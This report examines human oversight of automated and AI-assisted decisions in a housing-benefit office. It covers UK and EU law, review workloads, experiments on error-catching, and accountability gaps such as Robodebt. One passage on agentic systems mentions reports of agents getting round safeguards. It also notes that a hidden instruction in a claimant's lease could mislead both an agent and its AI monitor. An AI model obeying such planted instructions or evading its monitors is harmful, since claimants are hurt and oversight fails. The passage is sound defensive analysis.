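The ICO, the British data protection regulator, explains the ordinary test for human involvement in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should take the relevant data into account, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the result. She has to do this in every case, before the decision applies to anyone. Spot checks do not satisfy the test because the unchecked decisions get no human involvement. Work on the system's design does not satisfy it either. On this view, the Director's monthly sample is useful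 quality control, but every grant remains an automated decision.

The Director would be safer providing the full safeguards for her fixed program for simple grants, because the guidance gives approval or refusal of housing support as an example of a decision with legal effect. She might hope to rely on another passage, under which a system makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a simple rule that a human has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Her program comes close to that.

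The guidance is still a draft and will feed into a statutory code of practice, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A public body outside these provisions may still owe people a human review under other law. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on British public services, advises that any such review be timely, meaningful and competent.

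### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act starts earlier, with the design of the system. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to control access to essential public services. The housing office's recommendation system would very probably be one of these. Article 14, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider, usually the supplier, to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable those people to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

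Supervisors must first be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. For example, if the system often misreads handwritten payslips, the supplier should tell the housing officials and give them a way to see when these errors increase.

Officials must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. This is perhaps the weakest measure on the list, because officials can know about the bias and still be prone to it. A supplier could also argue that a warning on the screen is enough to meet the requirement.

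The third measure is to ensure that officials can interpret the system's output. If the screen displays "80 per cent confidence", an official needs to know whether 80 of 100 similar recommendations proved correct or the number is only an internal score.

Officials must also be free to ignore, override or reverse the output. This depends partly on the software, because an official who disagrees with a refusal can do little if they cannot enter an approval in the database.

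Lastly, the people supervising the system must be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". For housing support, the button should block new grants but let payments on existing ones continue, since tenants' rent falls due whether or not the system is running.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each case. The article comes closest to requiring this for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people with the necessary skill, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty, this rule does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

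The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence" (here meaning skill, not legal power), training, authority and support. The organisation must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the organisation must tell them.

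The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The Director's housing grants also last six months, so a claimant who disputes her last payment might find that the record of the decision is gone. The Director should keep the logs until the deadline for appeals has passed.

Neither article specifies how long a review should take, and Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own staff. An authority could appoint skilled people with full powers and give each 200 files a day to review. A court might hold that "necessary support" includes enough time, but this is not explicit in the text.

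Public bodies also have time to prepare. After a postponement in 2026, the duties for listed uses such as benefits apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems already in service by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A timetable by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities. An office that launches its system in early 2027 might therefore have more than three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it, although the GDPR applies throughout.

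### Five officials or one

Reviewing the 3,000 recommendations at 12 minutes each takes 600 hours a month. An official has about 120 hours a month for casework, so the office needs five officials. At 2 minutes each, the reviews take 100 hours, and one official could complete them.

If an official needed 40 minutes to decide each claim without the system, the 3,000 claims would take 2,000 hours. Even a thorough 12-minute review would cut that by 70 per cent. An official might use the 12 minutes on Marta's claim as follows.

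| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read Marta's letter and the record of the missed appointment | 3 |
| Compare the payslips with the system's income figure | 3 |
| Check the lease and the household against the register | 2 |
| Judge whether she had a good reason | 2 |
| Compare this with the recommendation and write down the reasons | 2 |

In 2 minutes, an official can check that the name on the recommendation matches the claim, that the amount is below €900 and that the summary does not contradict itself. A simple program could do the first two checks faster and more reliably. In that time, she cannot compare several payslips with the income figure and weigh a mother's explanation. If she reads only the summary, she also cannot tell that it leaves out the hospital letter. The office can reduce that risk by listing every attached document at the top of the screen, with the list taken from the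 upload system rather than the AI, but somebody still has to open the documents.

Review times can shrink without anyone deciding that they should. If one of the five officials falls ill, the other four have 9.6 minutes for each file. If a second leaves and is not replaced, the remaining three have 7.2 minutes. The written procedure does not change, so an auditor should read it and also compare staff hours with the number of files.

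The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes something similar among employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most employers thought the tools only supported their managers' decisions, but the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but he studies the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. The findings come from private employers and do not measure how often this happened, but staff in a benefits office with a long queue have much the same incentives.

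The Director can counter this by giving more time to the recommendations that could hurt someone. If 1,000 of the 3,000 recommendations are for a refusal or a reduction, officials could spend 20 minutes on each of those and 8 minutes on each of the 2,000 proposed full grants. The total is still 600 hours. Eight minutes is enough to read a straightforward file, so these claimants still get a real review.

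### Making it possible to disagree

Giving an official time to review recommendations is of little use if she cannot act on what she finds. Suppose she can accept a recommendation with one click but needs her manager's signature to reject it. She formally has the authority to disagree, but each rejection takes a quarter of an hour and a slightly awkward conversation. The Director should make accepting and rejecting take equally long, for instance by requiring two sentences of reasons for either decision. Those reasons also provide the record of human involvement that the ICO wants organisations to keep.

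Performance targets can have the same effect as the manager's signature. If the office ranks staff by files closed per day, or treats every departure from the system's recommendations as an error to explain, staff have a career incentive to agree with the system. The office should judge a disagreement by whether it was right. An official who accepted a wrong recommendation should have to explain herself just as much as one who rejected a sound one.

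Officials also need to see the evidence, not only the system's account of it. They could read the documents and note a provisional answer before the recommendation appears. This slows the review, so an office might reserve it for proposed refusals. Officials' training should use real mistakes from the system, because a general course on AI will not teach them, for example, that this product misclassifies tax refunds as monthly income.

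A stop procedure has to work on a busy day. The duty officer must know that she may halt the program without asking anyone, and what will happen to the claims that pile up. At 300 grants a day, a five-day halt leaves 1,500 claims. If an official needs 15 minutes for each, that is 375 hours of unplanned work, or about three officials for a month. An office without that spare staff time will hesitate to halt the program. The Director could arrange for staff from another department to help, or pay a provisional first month to claimants who appear to qualify.

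### When actions outnumber reviewers

These calculations assume one recommendation per claim, but an agentic system creates many more things to check. Suppose the Director lets an agent collect missing documents for the 3,000 claims, and it takes 20 actions on each, such as searching a register or writing to an employer. Approving all 60,000 actions a month at 30 seconds each would take 500 hours, almost as long as deciding the claims. An official who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day would also soon stop reading the requests.

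It is more practical to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. The agent can look up an address in an approved register without approval, but an official must approve a letter to a landlord before the agent sends it. If each claim involves one such letter and the official spends a minute on each, 3,000 claims a month take 50 hours. She should see the letter itself and its recipient, not the agent's description of them.

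The office also has to supervise the process as a whole, as Rystrøm and colleagues argue. It could pause the agent automatically once the agent takes more than 40 actions on a single claim. It should make the agent log each planned action before carrying it out. Otherwise, if someone stops the agent halfway, a landlord might have received a letter that is not recorded in the file.

Regulators have only begun to work out what supervision they expect. In October 2026 the ICO contacted several developers after reports that agents had got round safeguards, and it opened a call for evidence that ran until 20 November. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) quotes the ICO's director of technology regulation as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". This means the organisation stays responsible, but it leaves open how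 the organisation should supervise 60,000 actions.

A second AI system could read the whole log and select which actions people review. The main reason to use one is scale, since otherwise nobody would look at most of the actions. If the second system flags 1,200 actions, officials can review them in 40 hours at 2 minutes each. This lets officials concentrate on the most unusual cases, and the second system checks the log as thoroughly at the end of the month as at the start.

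However, the second system then determines which mistakes a human can find. If the same supplier made both systems, they may share weaknesses, and a document that confuses the agent, such as a lease containing a hidden instruction, could also confuse its monitor. The office can reduce that risk by showing the monitor only the list of actions and not the claimants' documents, but the monitor then has less information for judging whether an action made sense. Officials may also come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that the agent made no mistakes.

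The office should therefore also review some unflagged actions, chosen at random. Reviewing 600 of them would take another 20 hours. If three are wrong, the same rate across all 58,800 unflagged actions would mean about 294 undetected mistakes a month. Three errors give only a rough estimate, so the office would need several months of results before relying on it.

Using a second system to choose which claims get a human decision is harder to defend. If it flagged 600 of the 3,000 recommendations and the rest went out unread, the Director could manage with one official instead of five. But the other 2,400 claimants would receive automated decisions, including refusals, which Schedule 1 does not allow. For these claims, an official should still open every file, and the second system should only be able to add scrutiny, for instance by pointing out that a summary omits one of the attached letters.

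## Testing whether human supervisors catch errors

The rules on human supervision assume that an official with time, training and the power to disagree will notice when the system is wrong. Experiments testing this assumption have so far had mixed results. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. The Director of Housing Support has given five officials 12 minutes for each of the 3,000 monthly recommendations, but she does not yet know how many errors they catch or how many they introduce.

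### Counting mistakes on both sides

Suppose 150 of the 3,000 recommendations are wrong. The catch rate is the share of these errors that officials correct. At a catch rate of 60 per cent, they correct 90 and miss 60.

Officials also reject some correct recommendations, perhaps because they misread a payslip. The share of correct recommendations that they overturn is the false overturn rate. If it is 3 per cent, they turn about 86 of the 2,850 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. With the 60 missed errors, that makes about 146 wrong decisions a month. The office would make 150 if it adopted every recommendation unread, so the five officials' 600 hours of review reduce the total by about four.

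The same calculation works for any office:

total errors = W × (1 − c) + R × f

Here W is the number of wrong recommendations, R the number of right ones, c the catch rate and f the false overturn rate. Review lowers the total number of errors only if officials remove more errors (W × c) than they add (R × f). The Director's officials remove 90, so the total falls only if they overturn less than about 3.2 per cent of the correct recommendations. If they overturned 1 per cent, the total would fall to about 89.

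| Wrong recommendations out of 3,000 | Catch rate | False overturn rate | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 3% | 300 | 201 |
| 150 | 60% | 3% | 150 | 146 |
| 150 | 60% | 1% | 150 | 89 |
| 30 | 60% | 3% | 30 | 101 |

The last row shows that better AI can make supervision harder. When a system makes only 30 errors, officials have few to catch and 2,970 correct recommendations they could wrongly overturn. They would have to keep their false overturn rate below about 0.6 per cent to remove more errors than they add. An office that upgrades its system may therefore find that the same officials, working as carefully as before, now increase the total number of errors.

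The rate at which officials agree with the system is the easiest figure to collect, but it shows almost none of this. The Director's officials depart from 176 recommendations, so they agree 94 per cent of the time. Officials who rejected 176 recommendations at random would have the same agreement rate, but they would catch about 9 errors and overturn 167 correct recommendations, leaving about 308 wrong decisions in total.

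A simple total also gives every mistake equal weight, although the Director considers some mistakes worse than others. Suppose 100 of the 150 wrong recommendations are among the 1,000 proposed refusals and reductions, and the other 50 are among the 2,000 proposed grants. Without review, 100 people wrongly lose money. Officials reviewing at the original rates would correct 60 of these errors, but they would also take money from about 59 people whom the system had rightly proposed to pay. About 99 people would then wrongly lose money, most of whom would have been paid correctly without review.

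The Director could ask a second official to review any grant that the first wants to refuse or reduce, which would be about 89 a month. If the second official saved two-thirds of the 59 correct grants among them, about 60 people would wrongly lose money instead of 99, though she would probably also approve some wrong grants. The second review would make disagreement harder, which the office has otherwise tried to avoid, but only where the disagreement would cost a claimant money.

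### Experiments with scores and predictions

A low catch rate can come from automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes and tends to raise the false overturn rate. In a third pattern, selective adherence, people follow advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result and also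 varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias. This time it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade as officials forget the scandal. The comparison is also narrower than the Director's question, because it tests only whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser. Officials who trust both too much would show no difference.

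*‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers using a mock crime-prediction system showed a form of selective adherence: they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. Explanations from the system made no difference to their trust. Such officers can catch errors that strike them as odd, but they will tend to miss any error they would have made themselves.

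The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, using 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked them to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. Participants followed the recommendations in 55 per cent of cases, whichever system they came from. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions, but not nationality bias. In its account of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

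The participants were not public officials, but officials would probably fail for the same reason. A loan officer who sees one rejected applicant cannot tell whether the system rejects foreigners more often than equally qualified citizens. The Director should therefore compare outcomes across groups instead of expecting her five officials to notice any disparity.

Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better at catching errors in their risk scores. They use the family screening tool, which scores reports from 1 to 20, to help decide which ones to investigate. After the tool launched in August 2016, a technical fault fed wrong data into some of the calculations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown, across 11,802 reports.

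The workers often compensated when the fault made a family look safer than it should have. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Later visits supported their choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

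Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers overrode this label, leaving the report uninvestigated, in 43 per cent of the cases where it was a mistake. But they also overrode it in 34 per cent of all cases, so much of this may have been general scepticism. The 43 per cent is also not strictly the share of errors caught, because the corrected score is only what the tool should have displayed and can itself be wrong about the family.

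De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several likely reasons for the good results. Workers could still open the original records, which showed the correct history even when the tool had misread it. They had also learned the job before the tool was introduced. The tool gave them only a number, without an explanation that might have discouraged them from reading the file. The study examined an accidental fault after it happened, so it cannot separate these causes. A new recruit who has only worked with recommendations might do worse.

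*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether newly arrested people can go free on a signed promise to return to court or must first deposit cash bail. Court staff gave the judge a printed risk assessment only if the case number ended in an even digit. In early data covering 1,891 cases, the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

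The judge's errors are difficult to count because when someone stays in jail, nobody learns whether they would have come back to court. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues showed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that random assignment makes it possible to estimate the difference between two error rates even when neither rate is known. In the interim data, the judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when she did not see it and about 75 per cent when she did, but her rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly.

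Following the tool alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge made, mainly because the tool recommended bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. But access to the tool did not measurably improve the judge's decisions, and an agency that compared only the judge and the tool would have missed this. The trial covered a single court and an old type of formula with nine inputs, so it offers little guidance on how well a reviewer would check several paragraphs of plausible prose.

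### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The most direct evidence on language models in benefits work comes from Los Angeles. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations that help people apply for public programmes. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. She could if she was a pensioner, but not if she was of working age and had no disability.

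A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each of the 45 questions, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong, from none to 21. All the suggestions came from real language models, and experts on the programme's errors chose the most helpful correct one and the most plausible wrong one for each question. A benefits office could run this kind of planted-error test.

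Caseworkers without the chatbot correctly answered 38 per cent of the questions that had a wrong suggestion available, compared with only about 19 per cent for those who saw a wrong suggestion. The drop was largest on the easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75 to about 30 per cent. The wrong suggestions evidently led many caseworkers to miss questions they would otherwise have got right.

Correct suggestions raised accuracy on the same questions to 73 per cent, so caseworkers still answered 27 per cent wrongly despite seeing the right answer. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall an "AI underreliance plateau". Across the whole test, caseworkers with a chatbot that was at least 96 per cent accurate averaged 76 per cent. This was well above the control group's 49 per cent, but the chatbot alone would have made at most two mistakes in 45 questions.

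The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and their agreement did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. More years of experience helped only slightly.

The problem is therefore hard to fix by telling officials to trust the system more or less. If they cannot distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones, trusting it more leads them to overturn fewer right recommendations but also to catch fewer wrong ones. A general warning about errors has the opposite effect. Officials can improve on both only if they can check individual answers, for example against the text of the rule the chatbot relied on. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the rule and are testing whether this improves accuracy as well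 as trust.

They consider unused correct advice the larger problem, since chatbots keep improving. That is reasonable for caseworkers who want to give clients the best available answer. But the 19 per cent matters more to a legislature that relies on officials to stop a system's mistakes.

The result is not a forecast of how officials in the housing office would perform. The questions were deliberately hard, and the participants were generalists who cover a dozen or more programmes and do not decide claims themselves. The researchers asked them not to look anything up. Participants spent a median of about 37 seconds on each question with the chatbot and 38 without it, and 37 per cent failed an attention check. Officials with 12 minutes and the original documents ought to do better, but those with 2 minutes and only a summary would be working in conditions similar to the study's.

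The experiment used models from 2024, which newer ones have surpassed. This matters less than it would in most studies, because the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy themselves and included a perfectly accurate version. Newer models may still change how convincing a wrong answer looks.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* covers the same experiment and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Use of the chatbot tended to decline over the pilot, so staff may find a tool less useful in daily work than a test suggests. The report's headline 40 per cent improvement in accuracy appears to be the same gain of 21 percentage points, expressed relative to the control group's 49 per cent.

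### Adjudicators who edit the model's drafts

In Colorado, officials working with a language model improved on its output. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with the state's labour department on unemployment claims. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an official called an adjudicator sends one or both of them further questions. The researchers trained a small language model to suggest topics and draft these questions. The adjudicator could edit, delete or add to the draft.

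Eight adjudicators took part, using real claims that the department had already decided. Each worked one week with the model and one week without it, in a randomised order, so the researchers could compare each person's work under both conditions. The adjudicators produced 788 drafts. Six senior and quality-control staff compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

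The adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged 22 per cent of the time and discarded it almost entirely only 1 per cent of the time. Across 202 comparisons, the quality staff clearly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own, so the adjudicators' edits were improving the output. Some of the drafts used unchanged may have needed no edits, so the 22 per cent figure is not evidence of carelessness.

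However, the model gave the adjudicators no measurable help on average. It saved them 4 seconds per claim, which could easily be chance, and the quality staff did not significantly prefer the drafts written with it. Questionnaires were slightly longer with the model, at 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. All eight adjudicators still found the tool useful, and half believed that it saved time, so a staff survey alone would have supported buying it.

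The model may have a benefit that the average does not show. Two adjudicators reported that it often suggested topics they would have missed. The quality staff rated the drafts these two wrote without the model well below their colleagues', and the gap disappeared in the drafts they wrote with it. Two people are too few to establish this benefit, but it would matter in an office that has to train many new staff at once.

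Quality staff also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to those the department had originally sent on the same claims, by 56 per cent to 26 per cent. Magesh and colleagues think the participants may have been unusually skilled, had less time pressure than usual, or taken more care because they were being studied. Any of these would also make reviewers look better at correcting AI in a trial than they are in everyday work.

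The Colorado trial did not produce a catch rate, because nobody planted errors and a questionnaire has no single correct answer. The task was also easier to supervise, because an adjudicator who sees a pointless question or notices that one is missing can fix it with what is on her screen. An official cannot do the same with a summary that omits Marta's hospital letter. Together with the Allegheny County findings, the trial suggests that people supervise AI best when they know the job well and have the evidence in front of them, and the Los Angeles caseworkers had the least knowledge and evidence.

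### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm even when agencies obey them. He found that people are unable to perform the tasks the policies assign to them, and that the promise of human oversight still makes a faulty system look safe. An agency can therefore adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject. When the tool fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who was meant to catch the mistake.

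Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision at all and to show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The evidence supports his proposal better than his first claim. Allegheny's workers corrected for many scores that were too low, and Colorado's adjudicators improved most of the drafts, so the conclusion that people generally cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. But the record is mixed, and these successes are relevant to another agency only if its staff, task and working conditions are similar. Only testing can establish that, which is a reason to demand evidence in each case.

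Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm or makes things worse. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the EU's AI Act should make such tests compulsory. It accepted that oversight sometimes works, but described an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how it worked. The Act as adopted does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

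A harder objection to Green is that he places the burden of proof only on the new method. Officials without AI also make many mistakes. Magesh and colleagues cite federal figures according to which 44 per cent of refusals of American food assistance are incorrect. An agency that forgoes AI because it cannot yet prove its oversight works might leave claimants with something worse. This is a good reason to test unaided officials by the same standard, but not to skip the test, because without it nobody knows which arrangement is worse.

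Another reply is that a human decision has purposes besides accuracy, such as giving Marta a hearing. The housing office's calculation leaves these out, so it cannot by itself justify removing the five officials, even if their review adds errors. But if the Director keeps them to provide a fair hearing, she should not tell parliament that they are catching the system's mistakes.

Green is right that the agency should bear the burden. Only the agency has the files and staff to carry out the test, which does not have to be expensive.

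### Planting known errors

To find the catch rate, the Director needs recommendations that she knows are wrong. She can make them from closed claims, with the names and identifying details changed, and slip them into the officials' normal queue. The number she needs depends on how precise the answer has to be. The usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected catch rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95 per cent confidence. With an expected rate of 60 per cent and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 92.2, so she needs 93 planted errors. Reviewing them takes about 19 hours of staff time at 12 minutes each.

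If officials catch 56 of the 93, their true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. That range is narrow enough to tell a working review from a useless one, but too wide to show whether review reduces the number of wrong decisions. With a false overturn rate of 3 per cent, there would be about 161 wrong decisions a month at a catch rate of 50 per cent and about 131 at 70 per cent, compared with 150 without review. Reducing the margin of error from 10 percentage points to 5 would require 369 planted errors.

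The 93 files provide little information about any one official. Each of the five would see about 19, which gives a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points either way. The formula also assumes that each catch is independent, but an official's habits and bad days can affect several of her files, so the real margin for the office is somewhat wider. The Director should use the results to fix the procedure and tell staff so in advance, or they will put their effort into guessing which files are tests.

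Planted errors are useful only if they resemble the errors the system makes. An official who notices a claimant's age recorded as 140 may still miss the absence of a required letter. The office can collect real mistakes from appeals and corrections, such as a tax refund that the system counted as monthly income, and reproduce them in other files. It should record the results separately for each kind of mistake, because an overall detection rate of 60 per cent could mean that officials catch nearly every wrong income figure and almost no missing documents.

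The planted files should also stay rare. If one file in five were wrong, officials would soon become more suspicious, and both their catch rate and false overturn rate would rise. Spreading 93 planted errors over three months adds 31 to each month's 150 real ones, so the share of wrong recommendations rises only from 5 to about 6 per cent.

The test should not affect any real person. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it would be unethical to show child-welfare workers false scores about real families as an experiment, and the same objection applies to experimenting with a real tenant's rent. The payment service must recognise each test claim and pay nothing, and the office must block any letters or outside register queries that the claim triggers. The office can keep a list of the test files where reviewers cannot open it, and use it afterwards to remove those files from its statistics.

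Measuring the false overturn rate requires another method. Estimating a rate of 3 per cent to within 1 point would take more than 1,100 recommendations that the office knew to be correct. Re-examining every real recommendation that officials reject, 176 a month in the example, takes less work. Two experienced colleagues could decide these claims again without seeing the system's recommendation or the first official's decision. At 20 minutes per claim, re-examining each claim once takes about 59 hours. If the colleagues agree with the system's recommendation in 86 of the 176 claims, that gives the Director her figure for false overturns, subject to any mistakes the colleagues make.

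For some claims, the office cannot know which decision is right. Reasonable officials might disagree, for example, over whether a child's illness excuses a second missed appointment. In such cases, the Director could copy the Colorado method by showing senior staff two anonymous decisions, with the reasons for each, and asking which they would rather defend to the claimant.

Catch rates can also change as staff get used to a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies trials partly by whether they took explicit steps to measure this. A 45-question test cannot measure how well an official catches errors after seeing 5,000 recommendations. A housing official handling 600 files a month reaches that number in less than nine months, so testing only in the first week of use is not enough. The Director could plant a new set of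 errors every quarter.

### Comparing officials with and without the system

A good catch rate does not establish that the recommendations help. The Director should also measure how well her officials decide without them, as was done in Dane County. She could withhold the recommendation from 100 randomly chosen claims a month and have officials decide them from the documents alone. At 40 minutes per claim instead of 12, this would take about 47 extra hours a month. Colleagues who do not know which group a claim came from can then check samples from both groups.

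The same person may claim several times during the trial. If she moves between groups, an official could find an earlier recommendation in her file and use it as a starting point. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in child protection that avoided this problem by assigning each household to a group when it first appeared and keeping it there. Staff therefore never saw a score for a family in the control group during the trial. A housing office can assign claimants in the same way.

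Recommendations may help officials with some kinds of claim and not others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County data to estimate when the judge should see the recommendation. The best rule they found would show it only for arrestees who score high on all the risks the system measures, although the expected improvement was small. The Director might find that recommendations help officials assess irregular incomes but mislead them about reasons for missed appointments. She could then keep the income calculation and have the system leave blank whether Marta had a good reason.

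## Who answers for a wrong decision

Even an office that tests its supervisors will send out some wrong decisions. A claimant who loses money because of one needs somebody to put it right and may also want to know who was to blame, and both can take years. Australia's government stopped an unlawful automated debt scheme in 2019, but many of its victims were still due compensation in late 2026.

### Answering to a forum

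Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, either an official or a whole agency, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more broadly, to mean good government in general, but this narrower definition makes it possible to check whether accountability exists in a given case.

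An office that publishes its system's error rate is open about its performance, but it is not accountable until a forum, such as an ombudsman or a parliament, examines the figure. The consequences can be informal, and a different body can impose them. For example, ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public bodies, usually cannot enforce their recommendations, but a parliament that reads their reports can put pressure on a minister.

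The bodies that hold an agency to account also apply different standards. A court checks whether a decision was lawful, while an auditor may ask whether the agency spent its money well. An agency can therefore satisfy one body for years and then fail before another, as the Dutch tax authority did.

### Four kinds of accountability gap

Writers on the accountability gap have described several different failures, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The maker or operator of a machine traditionally answers for what it does. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that if a machine learns, neither of them can in principle predict its behaviour, so neither can fairly take the blame. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

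This argument is weaker for a public office than it looks. An agency may be unable to predict which cases a model will get wrong, but it can measure roughly how many, and it chose to use the model anyway. The model's behaviour is also more predictable if the agency tests each version and leaves it unchanged until the next. Many legal systems make a dog's owner pay for a bite she could not have foreseen. The law can likewise make someone pay for a model's unforeseen error, even if nobody is to blame for it.

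The problem of many hands is older than machine learning. Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. In his view, blaming whoever is at the top, or the whole group, distorts the idea of responsibility. He would instead look at whether each person helped cause the result and did so willingly, and then examine that person's excuses. An AI system adds more contributors, such as the supplier that trained the model and the engineer who set the threshold for a warning. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, lawyers and policy staff each relied on the other to understand the change in the law.

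Bovens describes four ways a forum, such as a court, can assign responsibility when many people contributed to a decision. It can hold the organisation liable, make its head answer for everything, treat every member as responsible, or judge each person on their own contribution. The last is the fairest but requires the most evidence. Courts often hold the organisation liable because they then don't have to identify the individuals responsible.

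Sometimes the wrong person takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One example in the paper is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to rely on a misleading substitute reading. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging. An official who has two minutes to approve a summary is in a similar position, because her name is on the letter but she has little control over the result.

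A contestation gap exists when the person affected by a decision cannot find out why the agency made it, or cannot get anyone to reconsider it. Even if everyone inside the agency knows who is responsible for an error, nobody has to explain it because it never reaches a forum.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on simple averaging and used no AI in the present-day sense. The government compared benefit payments with the tax office's annual income figures, and if someone did not supply details of their earnings, it spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and so produce a debt she did not owe. She would then have to find her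 old payslips to disprove it.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, developed the Robodebt scheme, and the proposal went to Cabinet in 2015. The Department of Social Services, which was in charge of benefits policy, had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. An anti-corruption investigation found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while preparing the Cabinet submission, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*.

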